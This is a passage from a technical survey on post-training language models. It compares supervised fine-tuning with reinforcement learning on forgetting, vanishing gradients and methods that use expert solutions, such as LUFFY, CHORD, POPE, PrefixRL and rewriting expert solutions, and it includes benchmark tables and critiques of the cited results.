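| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

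GRPO always forgot the least and had the smallest KL, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But between SFT and Self-SFT, the method with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons. KL clearly separates reinforcement learning from SFT here, but it doesn't reliably rank the SFT runs. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52 across all the results, but this figure pools tasks with very different scales, since KL reaches the hundreds only on Countdown, and it uses KL estimates from 100 examples.

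The Self-SFT results do not fit the projection argument well. Self-SFT trains on correct answers sampled from the original model, whose distribution is the nearest perfect one according to the argument, and SFT on that distribution beat reinforcement learning in the parity task. Yet the smaller Llama model lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT, most likely because the model fits the particular answers in the dataset instead of the distribution they came from. A modest number of samples is enough to estimate a distribution over ten labels well, but five samples give little information about the distribution of long answers to a prompt.

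Iterative-SFT, which regenerates the answers at the start of each pass, matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on IFEval and MMLU with two Qwen models and caused little or no forgetting. SFT on answers collected throughout a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Data that are one pass old can therefore be recent enough to limit forgetting, without sampling at every update, which takes a lot of compute.

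Learning rates complicate the comparisons. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning. The different ranges probably did not disadvantage SFT, because both start at the same value and the comparison uses each method's best runs. They did not test whether even lower rates would have prevented forgetting with SFT. Chen and colleagues set the rate by model size. When they cut it tenfold for Self-SFT, the model forgot less but could not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes.

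### Safety behaviour

Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because fine-tuning often erodes a model's safety training. They suggest that on-policy methods could help preserve safe behaviour, but their evidence is indirect because they report the safety scores only as part of the average over five tasks the model was not trained on.

An average across tasks can hide a serious loss on some of them. GRPO on MMLU raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by 0.2 points, but the result would be the same if both safety scores had fallen by 10 points and the other three had risen by 7. SFT's average drop of 38.5 points could also include only a small loss of safety, if the other scores fell more.

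In Razin and colleagues' DPO runs, models trained on their own samples came to refuse fewer unsafe requests. Those runs used fixed preference pairs and made many refusals less likely, so they are weak evidence about GRPO with a reward for correct answers. A method that preserved all earlier behaviour would also preserve any unsafe behaviour in the original model.

### Reinforcement learning with images

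In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that average scores hid large losses. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which handle images and text, on navigation, medical images or puzzles, and tested them on ten other benchmarks. GRPO on medical images brought the 2-billion-parameter model to 99.8% accuracy on that task, but its score on CountBenchQA, which asks how many objects are in a picture, was 67% lower than the original model's. Average scores stayed roughly flat because other benchmark scores improved. The model still wrote fluent reasoning, but the reasoning no longer matched the picture. SFT on the same domain caused a larger drop, 79% on the worst benchmark.

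Four text-only models forgot far less under reinforcement learning, which fits the two earlier studies. The difference may be due to the images, the novelty of the task, or both. Kumar and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues' argument that pre-training had largely covered the tasks used in earlier studies. In their own small experiment, a network trained only on clothing pictures learned digit parity with GRPO, and its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. The network in *RL's Razor* had been trained on parity before the experiment. The drop in clothing accuracy agrees with the simulation in which mode-seeking training loses the old mode when the new one is far away.

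A KL penalty on prompts from the new task did not reliably prevent losses, and the worst benchmark still fell by as much as 36%. Kumar and colleagues instead propose a penalty on sequences of random tokens. They record what the original model predicts at each position and penalise the model for changing those predictions during training. The penalty compares the average embedding vectors of the predicted tokens, so swapping a word for a near-synonym adds little to the penalty. With this method, the worst benchmark fell by between 0.1% and 9.1% in all nine combinations of model size and training domain. With enough sequences, random tokens protected the model at least as well as carefully chosen real examples did.

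### Solutions that training finds and then loses

On-policy training can also forget parts of the task it is learning. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked how often a model solved each test problem as training went on. If m(t) is its success rate on a problem at checkpoint t, and m*(t) is the best rate so far, then the change in average accuracy is

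$$\mathbb{E}[m(t) - m(0)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m^*(t) - m(0)]}_{\text{attained gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m^*(t) - m(t)]}_{\text{unrecovered loss}}$$

Standard reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy in mathematics by a net 10.7 points, with a 28.2-point gain partly offset by a 17.5-point loss. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so differences between methods are more informative than the absolute size of the loss.

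The set of training problems stayed fixed, but GRPO learns only from problems with both right and wrong sampled answers, so the useful problems changed as the model improved, and so did its answers. To test whether this drift causes forgetting, Shen and colleagues saved the answers with positive advantages from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced the unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming, it cut the loss from 12.4 to 4.3 points and raised final accuracy from 53.2% to 57.0%. The original order always produced a higher attained gain, and in two cases it also produced higher final accuracy.

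Shuffling is impossible in a live run because later answers do not exist yet, so the system replays earlier correct answers instead. It stores these as the model finds them and adds a small SFT term on a sample of them to each update. It favours problems that the model has recently solved less often and temporarily excludes those it has just replayed.

| Standard / with replay (%) | Accuracy | pass@64 | Unrecovered loss |
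|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 / 58.6 | 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.4 / 41.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.7 / 19.9 | 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Programming, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.5 / 59.6 | 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay improved pass@64 in all eight combinations tested, but its effect on single-attempt accuracy varied. The largest gain was on Cryptarithm, a generated puzzle task. Without replay, the model forgot how to solve some training problems, stopped sampling correct answers to them and so received no signal to relearn them. Learning had largely stopped within 150 updates, so the model had little left to forget.

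Replayed answers are off-policy, and they help because the current policy may no longer produce them. Unlike an expert's solutions, they were once likely enough for the model itself to generate. Training on them with SFT also avoids the unstable importance weights that a policy gradient would need. A KL penalty towards the original model was less effective in mathematics, because it protects only what that model could already do and also restrains new learning. In a sweep of learning rates, standard training collapsed at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the KL penalty did not reliably prevent this. Training with replay stayed stable at both rates.

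## Problems the model never solves on its own

A model can't learn to solve a problem from its own answers if all of them are wrong. When every reward in a group is 0, every advantage is 0 and the group adds nothing to the gradient. The case for using an expert's solutions is strongest for these problems, but it is difficult to learn from those solutions without the harm that training on answers far from the model's own distribution can cause.

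### How often a group contains a success

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of n answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1%, a group of eight contains a success about 0.8% of the time. The model writes 1,000 answers on average for each correct one, which can take 16 million tokens at 16,384 tokens per answer, the limit in Qu and colleagues' training runs. A group of 64 contains a success 6.2% of the time but takes eight times as much computation to generate. When Setlur and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 64 on very hard problems, accuracy still improved only slowly.

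Problems the model never solves can make up much of a training set. Qu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a public mathematics collection, with 32 attempts at each. Many training systems discard groups in which every answer earns the same reward, which saves computation but leaves the hardest problems out of training.

Changing the objective did not help. Qu and colleagues added an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, but entropy grew uncontrollably without making more of the hard problems solvable. They also tried rewarding the model directly for pass@k. If p is zero, pass@k is also zero, so this objective has nothing to reinforce either. When successes did occur, the pass@k objective narrowed the reward gap between right and wrong answers, and larger k gave worse results.

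### Gradients that vanish with the reward's variance

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the problem goes beyond unlucky samples. Even the exact gradient, averaged over every possible answer, is small when the reward varies little under the model. For a prompt x with expected reward V,

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x) \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\;\mathrm{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]^{2/3}$$

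where L is the answer length, STD is the standard deviation of the reward, and γ is the largest effect that a small change in the parameters can have on the logits. The bound applies whether the expected reward is high or low. A model that always earns the same mediocre score is therefore as stuck as one that always fails.

For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Its two-thirds power is 0.63 at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.001, so the theorem's bound falls by a factor of about six. The real gradient can be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier two-answer example, the exact gradient falls by a factor of 250 over the same range.

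The same limit holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. Optimisers such as Adam do not remove the problem, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch, and a prompt with a tiny gradient still has almost no influence next to the others. The SFT gradient has no such limit, because it doesn't depend on what the model samples.

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low reward that hardly varied. Reinforcement learning did little for these prompts, and it did worse relative to SFT in datasets where they were more common. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not help enough. A short SFT stage worked better. In some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward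 it reached after SFT on all of them.

A little expert data can therefore restart learning by making some better answers likely enough to sample. But when Qu and colleagues used SFT on human solutions, their more capable model got worse at mathematics, so later methods have tried to use expert data during reinforcement learning instead.

### Expert answers inside the batch

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which puts one expert answer into each GRPO group alongside seven of the model's own. The expert answers are reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 with correct final results. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean of all eight rewards, without division by the standard deviation. The expert answer therefore has less influence on a problem as the model learns to solve it. If all seven of the model's answers fail, the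 expert's advantage is 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. The expert's advantage falls to 0.375 if four of the seven succeed, and to zero if all seven do.

The expert's tokens also need an importance weight. Yan and colleagues treat the expert's probability for each token as 1, which avoids computing it and lets the expert and the policy use different tokenizers. The weight is then the policy's probability π, as in DFT, so a token with low probability under the policy has almost no effect. In their runs, this version mostly reinforced expert tokens that already had high probability under the policy, and entropy collapsed much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

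Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1). Differentiating gives a weight on each token's log-probability gradient of

$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi + 0.1)^2}$$

which peaks at π = 0.1. A token with probability 0.001 gets about ten times as much weight as before, and one with probability 0.9 gets a tenth as much.

Yan and colleagues used LUFFY, a method that draws on a much stronger model's reasoning, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems. Compared with earlier models trained with reinforcement learning alone, the resulting model scored an average of 6.4 points higher on six mathematics benchmarks and 6.2 points higher on three tests in other subjects. With Llama-3.1-8B, on-policy training worked only on a simplified set of problems, whereas LUFFY also worked on harder ones. These gains show that expert answers can help, but they don't establish that LUFFY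 is the best way to use them.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, keep the expert's answers out of the group and add a separate SFT term. The loss in their method, CHORD, is

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which μ, the weight on SFT, switches from 1 to 0. The best moment to switch is hard to find. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, its accuracy fell in the first few passes, rose above its starting level, and then slipped as the model overfitted. One version, CHORD-μ, therefore lowers μ gradually, from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. Holding μ constant did worse than lowering it, and could do worse than reinforcement learning alone.

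CHORD-μ also made the model adopt the expert's style entirely. Its mathematics answers grew from an average of 659 tokens to 6,081, close to the expert's 6,132. The other version, CHORD-φ, holds μ constant at 0.1 and multiplies each expert token's SFT loss by p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability under the policy. This reduces the influence of tokens with very high or very low probability. With CHORD-φ, answers averaged 2,444 tokens, and entropy neither spiked nor collapsed.

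| Weight on an expert token at probability | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LUFFY without shaping | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| LUFFY with shaping | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| CHORD-φ | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The table leaves out LUFFY's advantage and CHORD's μ, which scale all tokens in an answer equally. Both methods give very improbable tokens at most 1% of their SFT weight, so the model learns mainly from the parts of an expert's answer to which it already assigns moderate probability.

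Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 5,000 problems for SFT and 20,000 for reinforcement learning:

| Accuracy (%) | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 |
| Best SFT run, then GRPO | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 |
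| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 |

All four methods in the table that used the expert beat GRPO alone on the three mathematics competitions. Two other methods that used it did worse than GRPO on AIME 2024. A single pass of SFT followed by GRPO scored 11.9%, and a method that alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning scored 12.7%. CHORD-φ leads SFT followed by GRPO by only about one point on each AIME test, but SFT needed a search over learning rates and training lengths to get that close. On a tool-use benchmark with a smaller Llama model, GRPO alone scored 77.1% and CHORD-φ 78.5%, so the expert added little there. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-R1 with a weaker expert whose style was closer to the Llama model's, the methods that rely most on imitation could gain more.

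### Reports of failure

Results with LUFFY have varied widely. Qu and colleagues could not train a model stably with it on human solutions to their hard problems. This is probably because their model had already had extensive instruction training and was learning from people, whereas Yan and colleagues' main model was a base model with no settled style of answering and learned from another model's long traces. Zhang and colleagues also consider an instruction-tuned model harder to train on expert data than a base model.

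Huang, Jia and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* that adding expert likelihood to reinforcement learning speeds up entropy collapse and makes the model too deterministic to explore. Because probabilities sum to 1, raising the probability of the expert's answer lowers the total for all other answers.

The argument holds only when the expert's answer is already fairly likely. In the earlier three-answer example, the expert's answer started out rare, so entropy rose for about forty steps before it fell. The paper's runs show both patterns. Entropy collapsed early with RL-PLUS, another method that adds expert answers to reinforcement learning, but stayed too high when GRPO followed SFT.

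Their benchmark results are more persuasive. They used 9,695 geometry problems to train models that handle images and text, with GPT-4o as the expert. The table shows the first model's average scores on three geometry benchmarks and the second model's average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 39.5 | 45.4 |
| LUFFY | 38.6 | 33.7 |
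| RL-PLUS | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| CalibRL | 44.9 | 47.4 |

LUFFY and RL-PLUS did worse than GRPO without an expert, and on InternVL3-8B LUFFY did almost 12 points worse. CalibRL, the researchers' own method, doesn't use the expert's answer as a training target, but compares the policy's probability for each of its own answers with its probability for the expert's. It strongly raises the probability of correct answers that are less likely than the expert's, and strongly lowers the probability of wrong answers that are more likely. When an answer from a reference model replaced the expert's, CalibRL still averaged 42.7% on geometry, so more than half of its gain over GRPO did not depend on the expert.

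Another compromise keeps the expert's solution as the only target but changes how much weight it gets in training. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) sample two answers to each question and multiply the SFT loss by the share that are wrong. The method mostly improved on plain SFT, but its results against GRPO were mixed. Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4% on MATH-500 before training, 52.2% after SFT, 57.4% after weighted SFT and 59.4% after GRPO. If the model never solves a problem, however, the weight is always 1 and the method is the same as SFT on that problem.

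### An expert's opening as context

Expert solutions can also help without serving as training targets. A model that fails to solve a problem from the beginning may be able to finish a solution that an expert has started. If seeing the expert's first steps raises the model's success rate from 0.1% to 20%, the share of groups of eight answers with at least one correct rises from 0.8% to 83%. The model can then learn from its own attempts to finish the solution.

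Two methods from 2026 work this way. In Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), Qu and colleagues cut a human solution to each hard problem at evenly spaced points and let the untrained model try to continue from each one. They keep the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If no opening works, they pick a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution. The prompt then contains the problem, the opening and an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it.

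In PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues start from the model's own rare successes. They cut each successful answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gives three prefixed versions of every problem. These prefixes are usually long enough to include the key idea.

In both methods, the algorithm masks the gradient on the opening. With z for the opening and A_i for the advantage of the i-th of n answers, the gradient estimate for a prefixed problem is

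$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, z, y_{i,<t})$$

The inner sum covers only the tokens that the model wrote after the opening z. The opening is context, so the objective does not train the model to produce it, however improbable it is. The current policy has just sampled the remaining tokens, so they need only the usual importance weight to correct for delay. The model thus chooses its own actions from states that the expert reached. This reverses the arrangement in Lauffer and colleagues' software experiments, where the student started each task and the expert finished it.

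Both methods also mix the prefixed problems with the original ones, because the model won't be given a prefix in actual use. POPE uses equal numbers of each, while PrefixRL uses three prefixed problems for every original one.

### POPE's gains and the effect of easy problems

Qu and colleagues trained their model on 256 hard problems, with and without openings, and on problems it could already solve some of the time. All scores below are for problems without openings.

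| Accuracy (%) | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| With POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| With POPE | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| With POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

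The hard set is also the training set, so its scores measure how many training problems the model learned to solve. AIME and HMMT measure how well the skill transfers to new problems. When the model trained on hard problems alone, POPE raised pass@1 by only two points but pass@16 by almost ten. Its advantage on the hard set was much larger when the training mixture included easy problems, as most practical mixtures do. On AIME, adding easy problems helped more than POPE did.

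When the model trained without openings, the easy problems held back learning on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of on-policy training to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards. The formula p(1 − p) may explain this. The easy problems in the 256-problem set had a success rate of about 30%, which gives an expected gradient of 0.21 in the two-answer example, about 210 times that of a problem with a success rate of 0.1%. Because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, the easy ones determine how those parameters change.

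To test whether easy problems interfere with learning hard ones or only leave less training time for them, Qu and colleagues trained on one hard problem and one easy problem at a time. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly alongside an unrelated easy problem than it did when trained on the hard problem alone. An equally easy but closely related problem interfered less. Only pairing the hard problem with a version of itself that included the opening of a solution clearly sped up learning.

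### Why practice with an opening transfers

Qu and colleagues suggest that learning to finish a solution helps a model start one because long reasoning makes the two tasks overlap. A model given the opening of a solution often rechecks and restates it, which takes the model through situations close to the start of the problem. Once it can succeed from those situations, it only has to reach one of them without help.

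They tested this by changing the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to the opening. The model then solved more of the problems when given openings but had a lower pass@32 on the same problems without them, as their explanation predicts. A simpler possible explanation is that forbidding restatement removes the only direct training on what the opening contained, because training can reinforce those tokens only when the model writes them itself.

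Setlur and colleagues found that transfer can occur even when training includes no plain problems, an effect they call back-generalisation. Accuracy rose first on problems with openings about as long as those used in training, then on problems with shorter openings, and eventually on problems with none. When training used only very long openings, this progression took much longer, but gains were measurable after 800 steps.

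Setlur and colleagues doubt that joining a learned ending to a new beginning is the whole explanation. In one experiment, they trained a model on openings from a single solution, and more than half of these openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem. At first, close to 90% of the model's continuations used the theorem. This share fell steadily during training, while a different approach became more common, having started in under 2% of continuations. The same changes appeared when the model answered the problem without an opening, so it had evidently learned which strategy worked and had not just copied the opening. They infer that answers with and without openings share internal representations, so that training on one changes the other.

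### What PrefixRL guarantees and what it gained

Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policy for PrefixRL's mixture of plain and prefixed problems is also a best policy for the plain problems, which addresses the concern that training on altered problems could teach the model something other than how to solve the original ones. The theorem assumes that every collected answer is correct and that the model could represent a policy that always writes exactly those answers. Such a policy would get full reward on the plain problems, and also on the prefixed ones, because it would continue each prefix the way the collected answer does. Since one policy can maximise both parts of the objective, any policy that maximises their sum must maximise each part.

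The theorem describes the best possible policy, not the one that training finds. A second result concerns the speed of learning for an idealised version of the algorithm. After T updates with N sampled completions each, the shortfall in expected reward is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability 1 − δ. Here μ is the policy that writes the collected answers, π₀ is the starting model and |F| is the number of candidate functions for predicting reward. The first term stays manageable because this KL divergence is modest even for very rare successes.

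PrefixRL's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning can be exponential in the worst case. Suppose a problem takes 20 yes-or-no decisions and earns a reward only if all are right. Guessing from the start succeeds about once in a million attempts, but guessing after 19 correct decisions succeeds half the time. A learner can therefore learn the last decision first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. The practical version of PrefixRL uses only three openings per problem, none shorter than 40% of the answer, so it relies on back-generalisation to cover the other starting points.

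In the main experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained the distilled Llama-3.1-8B on their 1,000 very hard problems. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as the strongest alternative, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with about half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the first successes. Its final accuracy on the plain training problems was more than three times as high, a lead of over 45 percentage points. With Qwen3-4B, the lead was 30 points.

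The gains carried over to new problems. Llama's pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. PrefixRL also beat LUFFY and importance-weighted reinforcement learning by more than ten points on these tests. Its gradients were larger and less noisy than those of ordinary or importance-weighted training. It uses less computation partly because the model only has to write the end of most solutions.

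Openings that Qwen3-4B wrote for Llama were about as effective as Llama's own on both training and test problems, although they were further from Llama's distribution. Llama's openings also worked for Qwen3-4B. A text's distance from the policy therefore seems to matter much less when the text is used as context than when it is a training target.

### Knowledge the model lacks

An opening helps only if the model can understand it and build on it. If the model fails from every opening, all advantages are still zero and training on the prefixed problem also stalls. A longer opening would eventually let the model succeed, but one that contains most of the solution leaves little to learn. POPE also requires a model that can follow an instruction to continue someone else's work. Even with POPE, the model solved only 42.5% of the hard set within 16 attempts per problem (pass@16).

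PrefixRL also requires that some model solve the problem at least once. If no available model can, a person has to supply the opening.

Missing facts are a harder case. Suppose a proof depends on a lemma the model has never seen. If the opening includes the lemma, the model may finish the proof and earn a reward. But the mask removes the lemma's tokens from the gradient, so nothing directly trains the model to recall it when the opening is absent. The model can learn the lemma only indirectly, by restating it in its own answers. Qu and colleagues accept that conditioning on a solution may not be enough for such problems, and the model may need training targets derived from the expert's solution. They leave open how to construct those targets without causing memorisation and unstable training.

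## Rewriting and selecting expert solutions to suit the learner

Before supervised fine-tuning, a model can retell an expert's solution in its own words, or an algorithm can pick the most suitable of several correct solutions. Both approaches change the data but not the training method. Unlike the masked openings in POPE and PrefixRL, the resulting text is a training target, so the model being trained can learn unfamiliar facts and steps from it directly.

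### Retelling solutions the model can't find

*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a dataset in three stages. The model first attempts each problem ten times, and the method keeps one correct attempt, chosen at random. If all ten fail, the model reads the expert's solution and tries ten more times, with instructions to use the solution only as guidance and to explain the reasoning in its own words. The expert's solution stays in the dataset only if these attempts fail too.

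Of about 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% alone and another 24% with guidance. The remaining 16% kept the expert's solution. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shares were 56%, 34% and 10%. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after SFT and after DFT, which weights each token's loss by the model's probability for that token.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
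|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT, expert solutions | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT, rewritten solutions | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| DFT, expert solutions | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| DFT, rewritten solutions | 42.0 | 24.1 |

SFT on the expert solutions made Llama worse, but SFT on rewritten solutions to the same problems made it better. Rewriting raised the average log-probability of a whole answer from −184 to −83 nats on problems Qwen solved alone, but only from −281 to −259 on problems it solved with guidance. The guided rewrites were still nearly as improbable as the expert solutions, yet they helped about as much as the unaided ones. With DFT, replacing the expert solutions only on the guided problems raised accuracy from 36.6% to 38.4%, and replacing them only on the unaided problems raised it to 38.8%.

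Checking the final answer is a weaker test once the model has seen the solution, because the model can copy the result after faulty reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, address this with a method called Hinted Decoding. It combines the model's next-token probabilities with and without the expert's answer in the prompt. Before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the combination is

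$$\log p = (1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{hint}} + \lambda \log p_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \lambda = \min(\beta H, 1)$$

where H is the entropy of the hinted prediction and β is a constant. The hinted prediction dominates where it is confident, which tends to be at decisive steps. Elsewhere the plain model has more influence, mostly over wording. Once the reasoning ends, the plain model writes the final answer without the hint. A mistake in the reasoning then usually leads to a wrong result, which the check can catch.

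Zhang, Liu and colleagues used this method on problems the model had failed at its first attempt, with DeepSeek-R1 as the expert. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 33.5% on three competition benchmarks before training and 30.1% after SFT on R1's solutions. The model reached 35.1% with ordinary retelling and 36.6% with Hinted Decoding. Three constant values of λ gave 33.2% to 34.0%, no real improvement on the 33.9% from training only on correct first attempts. SFT on R1's solutions also lowered the score of a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, from 43.6% to 39.4%, so earlier training on a teacher's text evidently doesn't make further training on it safe.

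### Moving expert answers closer by sampling

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, begin by defining the ideal rewritten dataset. Let p be the base model and S the set of answers equivalent to the expert's. For mathematics and science, equivalence means reaching the correct final answer using information from the expert's solution. The closest distribution to the base model that gives only answers in S is

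$$p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in S]}{\sum_{y' \in S} p(y')}$$

where closeness is KL(rewritten‖base). This is the same kind of projection as in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem on forgetting.

If the model can solve a problem, sampling answers and discarding the wrong ones produces draws from this distribution. For problems it can't solve, Karan and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which reaches a target distribution through a series of small random changes. Each step cuts the current answer at a random position. The base model, with the expert's solution in its prompt, then writes a new continuation. The algorithm accepts the new version y′ in place of y with probability

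$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')\,\kappa(y \mid y')}{p(y)\,\kappa(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where κ is the probability of proposing one version from the other. The expert's solution influences the proposals, but p is the answer's probability without that solution in the prompt. In theory, if every proposal stays in S, the chain converges to the target and KL(rewritten‖base) never rises from one step to the next.

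The practical version accepts any rewritten answer that is more probable under the base model. This saves computation but favours the most probable answers instead of sampling answers in proportion to their probability, so the theoretical guarantee no longer applies. The measured divergence still fell with more steps. Prompting for a correct answer can't ensure one, and between 94% and 96% of the rewritten answers were correct.

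A rewritten solution can reach the correct answer without preserving the expert's reasoning. In one published example, the original solution correctly describes oxane as a six-membered ring, while the rewritten version calls it a five-membered ring and still arrives at the right molar mass.

The algorithm builds each answer block by block, with N steps per block. For an answer of T tokens in blocks of B tokens, it generates about

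$$\frac{N T^2}{4B}$$

tokens. With ten steps and 32 blocks, that is about 80 times the length of the answer, the equivalent of ten GRPO groups of eight. The cost arises only once, before training.

Karan and colleagues tested the method on chemistry and medicine with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B. Each cell shows accuracy on new problems in the trained subject, then average accuracy on benchmarks in other subjects. UFT is reinforcement learning that uses expert solutions when generating rollouts. In self-distillation, the teacher is the model itself with the expert's solution in its prompt.

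| New task / other subjects (%) | Chemistry | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 / 60.3 | 31.5 / 42.2 | 35.3 / 60.3 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 / 52.0 | 24.3 / 38.9 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
| SFT on a single rewrite | 61.3 / 55.8 | – | 45.7 / 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 26.7 / 40.4 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
| GRPO | – | 45.7 / 41.4 | – |
| UFT | – | 47.0 / 42.1 | – |
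| SFT on resampled solutions | 66.0 / 58.6 | 49.5 / 42.0 | 45.8 / 51.6 |
| The same, then GRPO | – | 54.5 / 43.0 | – |

(The paper prints 59.7 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's average in other subjects, but the five scores behind it average 60.3.)

In chemistry, resampling gave the highest accuracy and the least forgetting of the trained models. In medicine, it was hardly better than a single rewrite, despite the extra computation. In mathematics, it beat GRPO by 3.8 points and UFT by 2.5 on the held-out problems. Karan and colleagues tuned the SFT settings but used default settings for reinforcement learning, so leads of this size are not conclusive.

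They also report beating reinforcement learning by 27 points on MATH500, but this result is harder to trust. The GRPO model scored 31.3% on MATH500 and 45.7% on the held-out problems, which should be harder because they leave out the easiest levels of the same collection. Unreadable answer formats could explain the low MATH500 score. The training set also has 8,230 problems, while the collection's standard training split has only 7,500, so the training set must include some of the standard test split, from which MATH500 was drawn.

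The evidence of new abilities comes from chemistry experiments with a third model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. After training on resampled solutions, its pass@k stayed clearly above the original model's up to very large k, and above self-distillation's for every k over 2. It solved some test problems that the original model never solved, with success rates as high as 67%. Training therefore did more than make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. However, the comparison doesn't include SFT on the original expert solutions, which contain the same chemistry, so the new abilities may come more from the expert's knowledge than from the resampling.

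### Style, content and correctness

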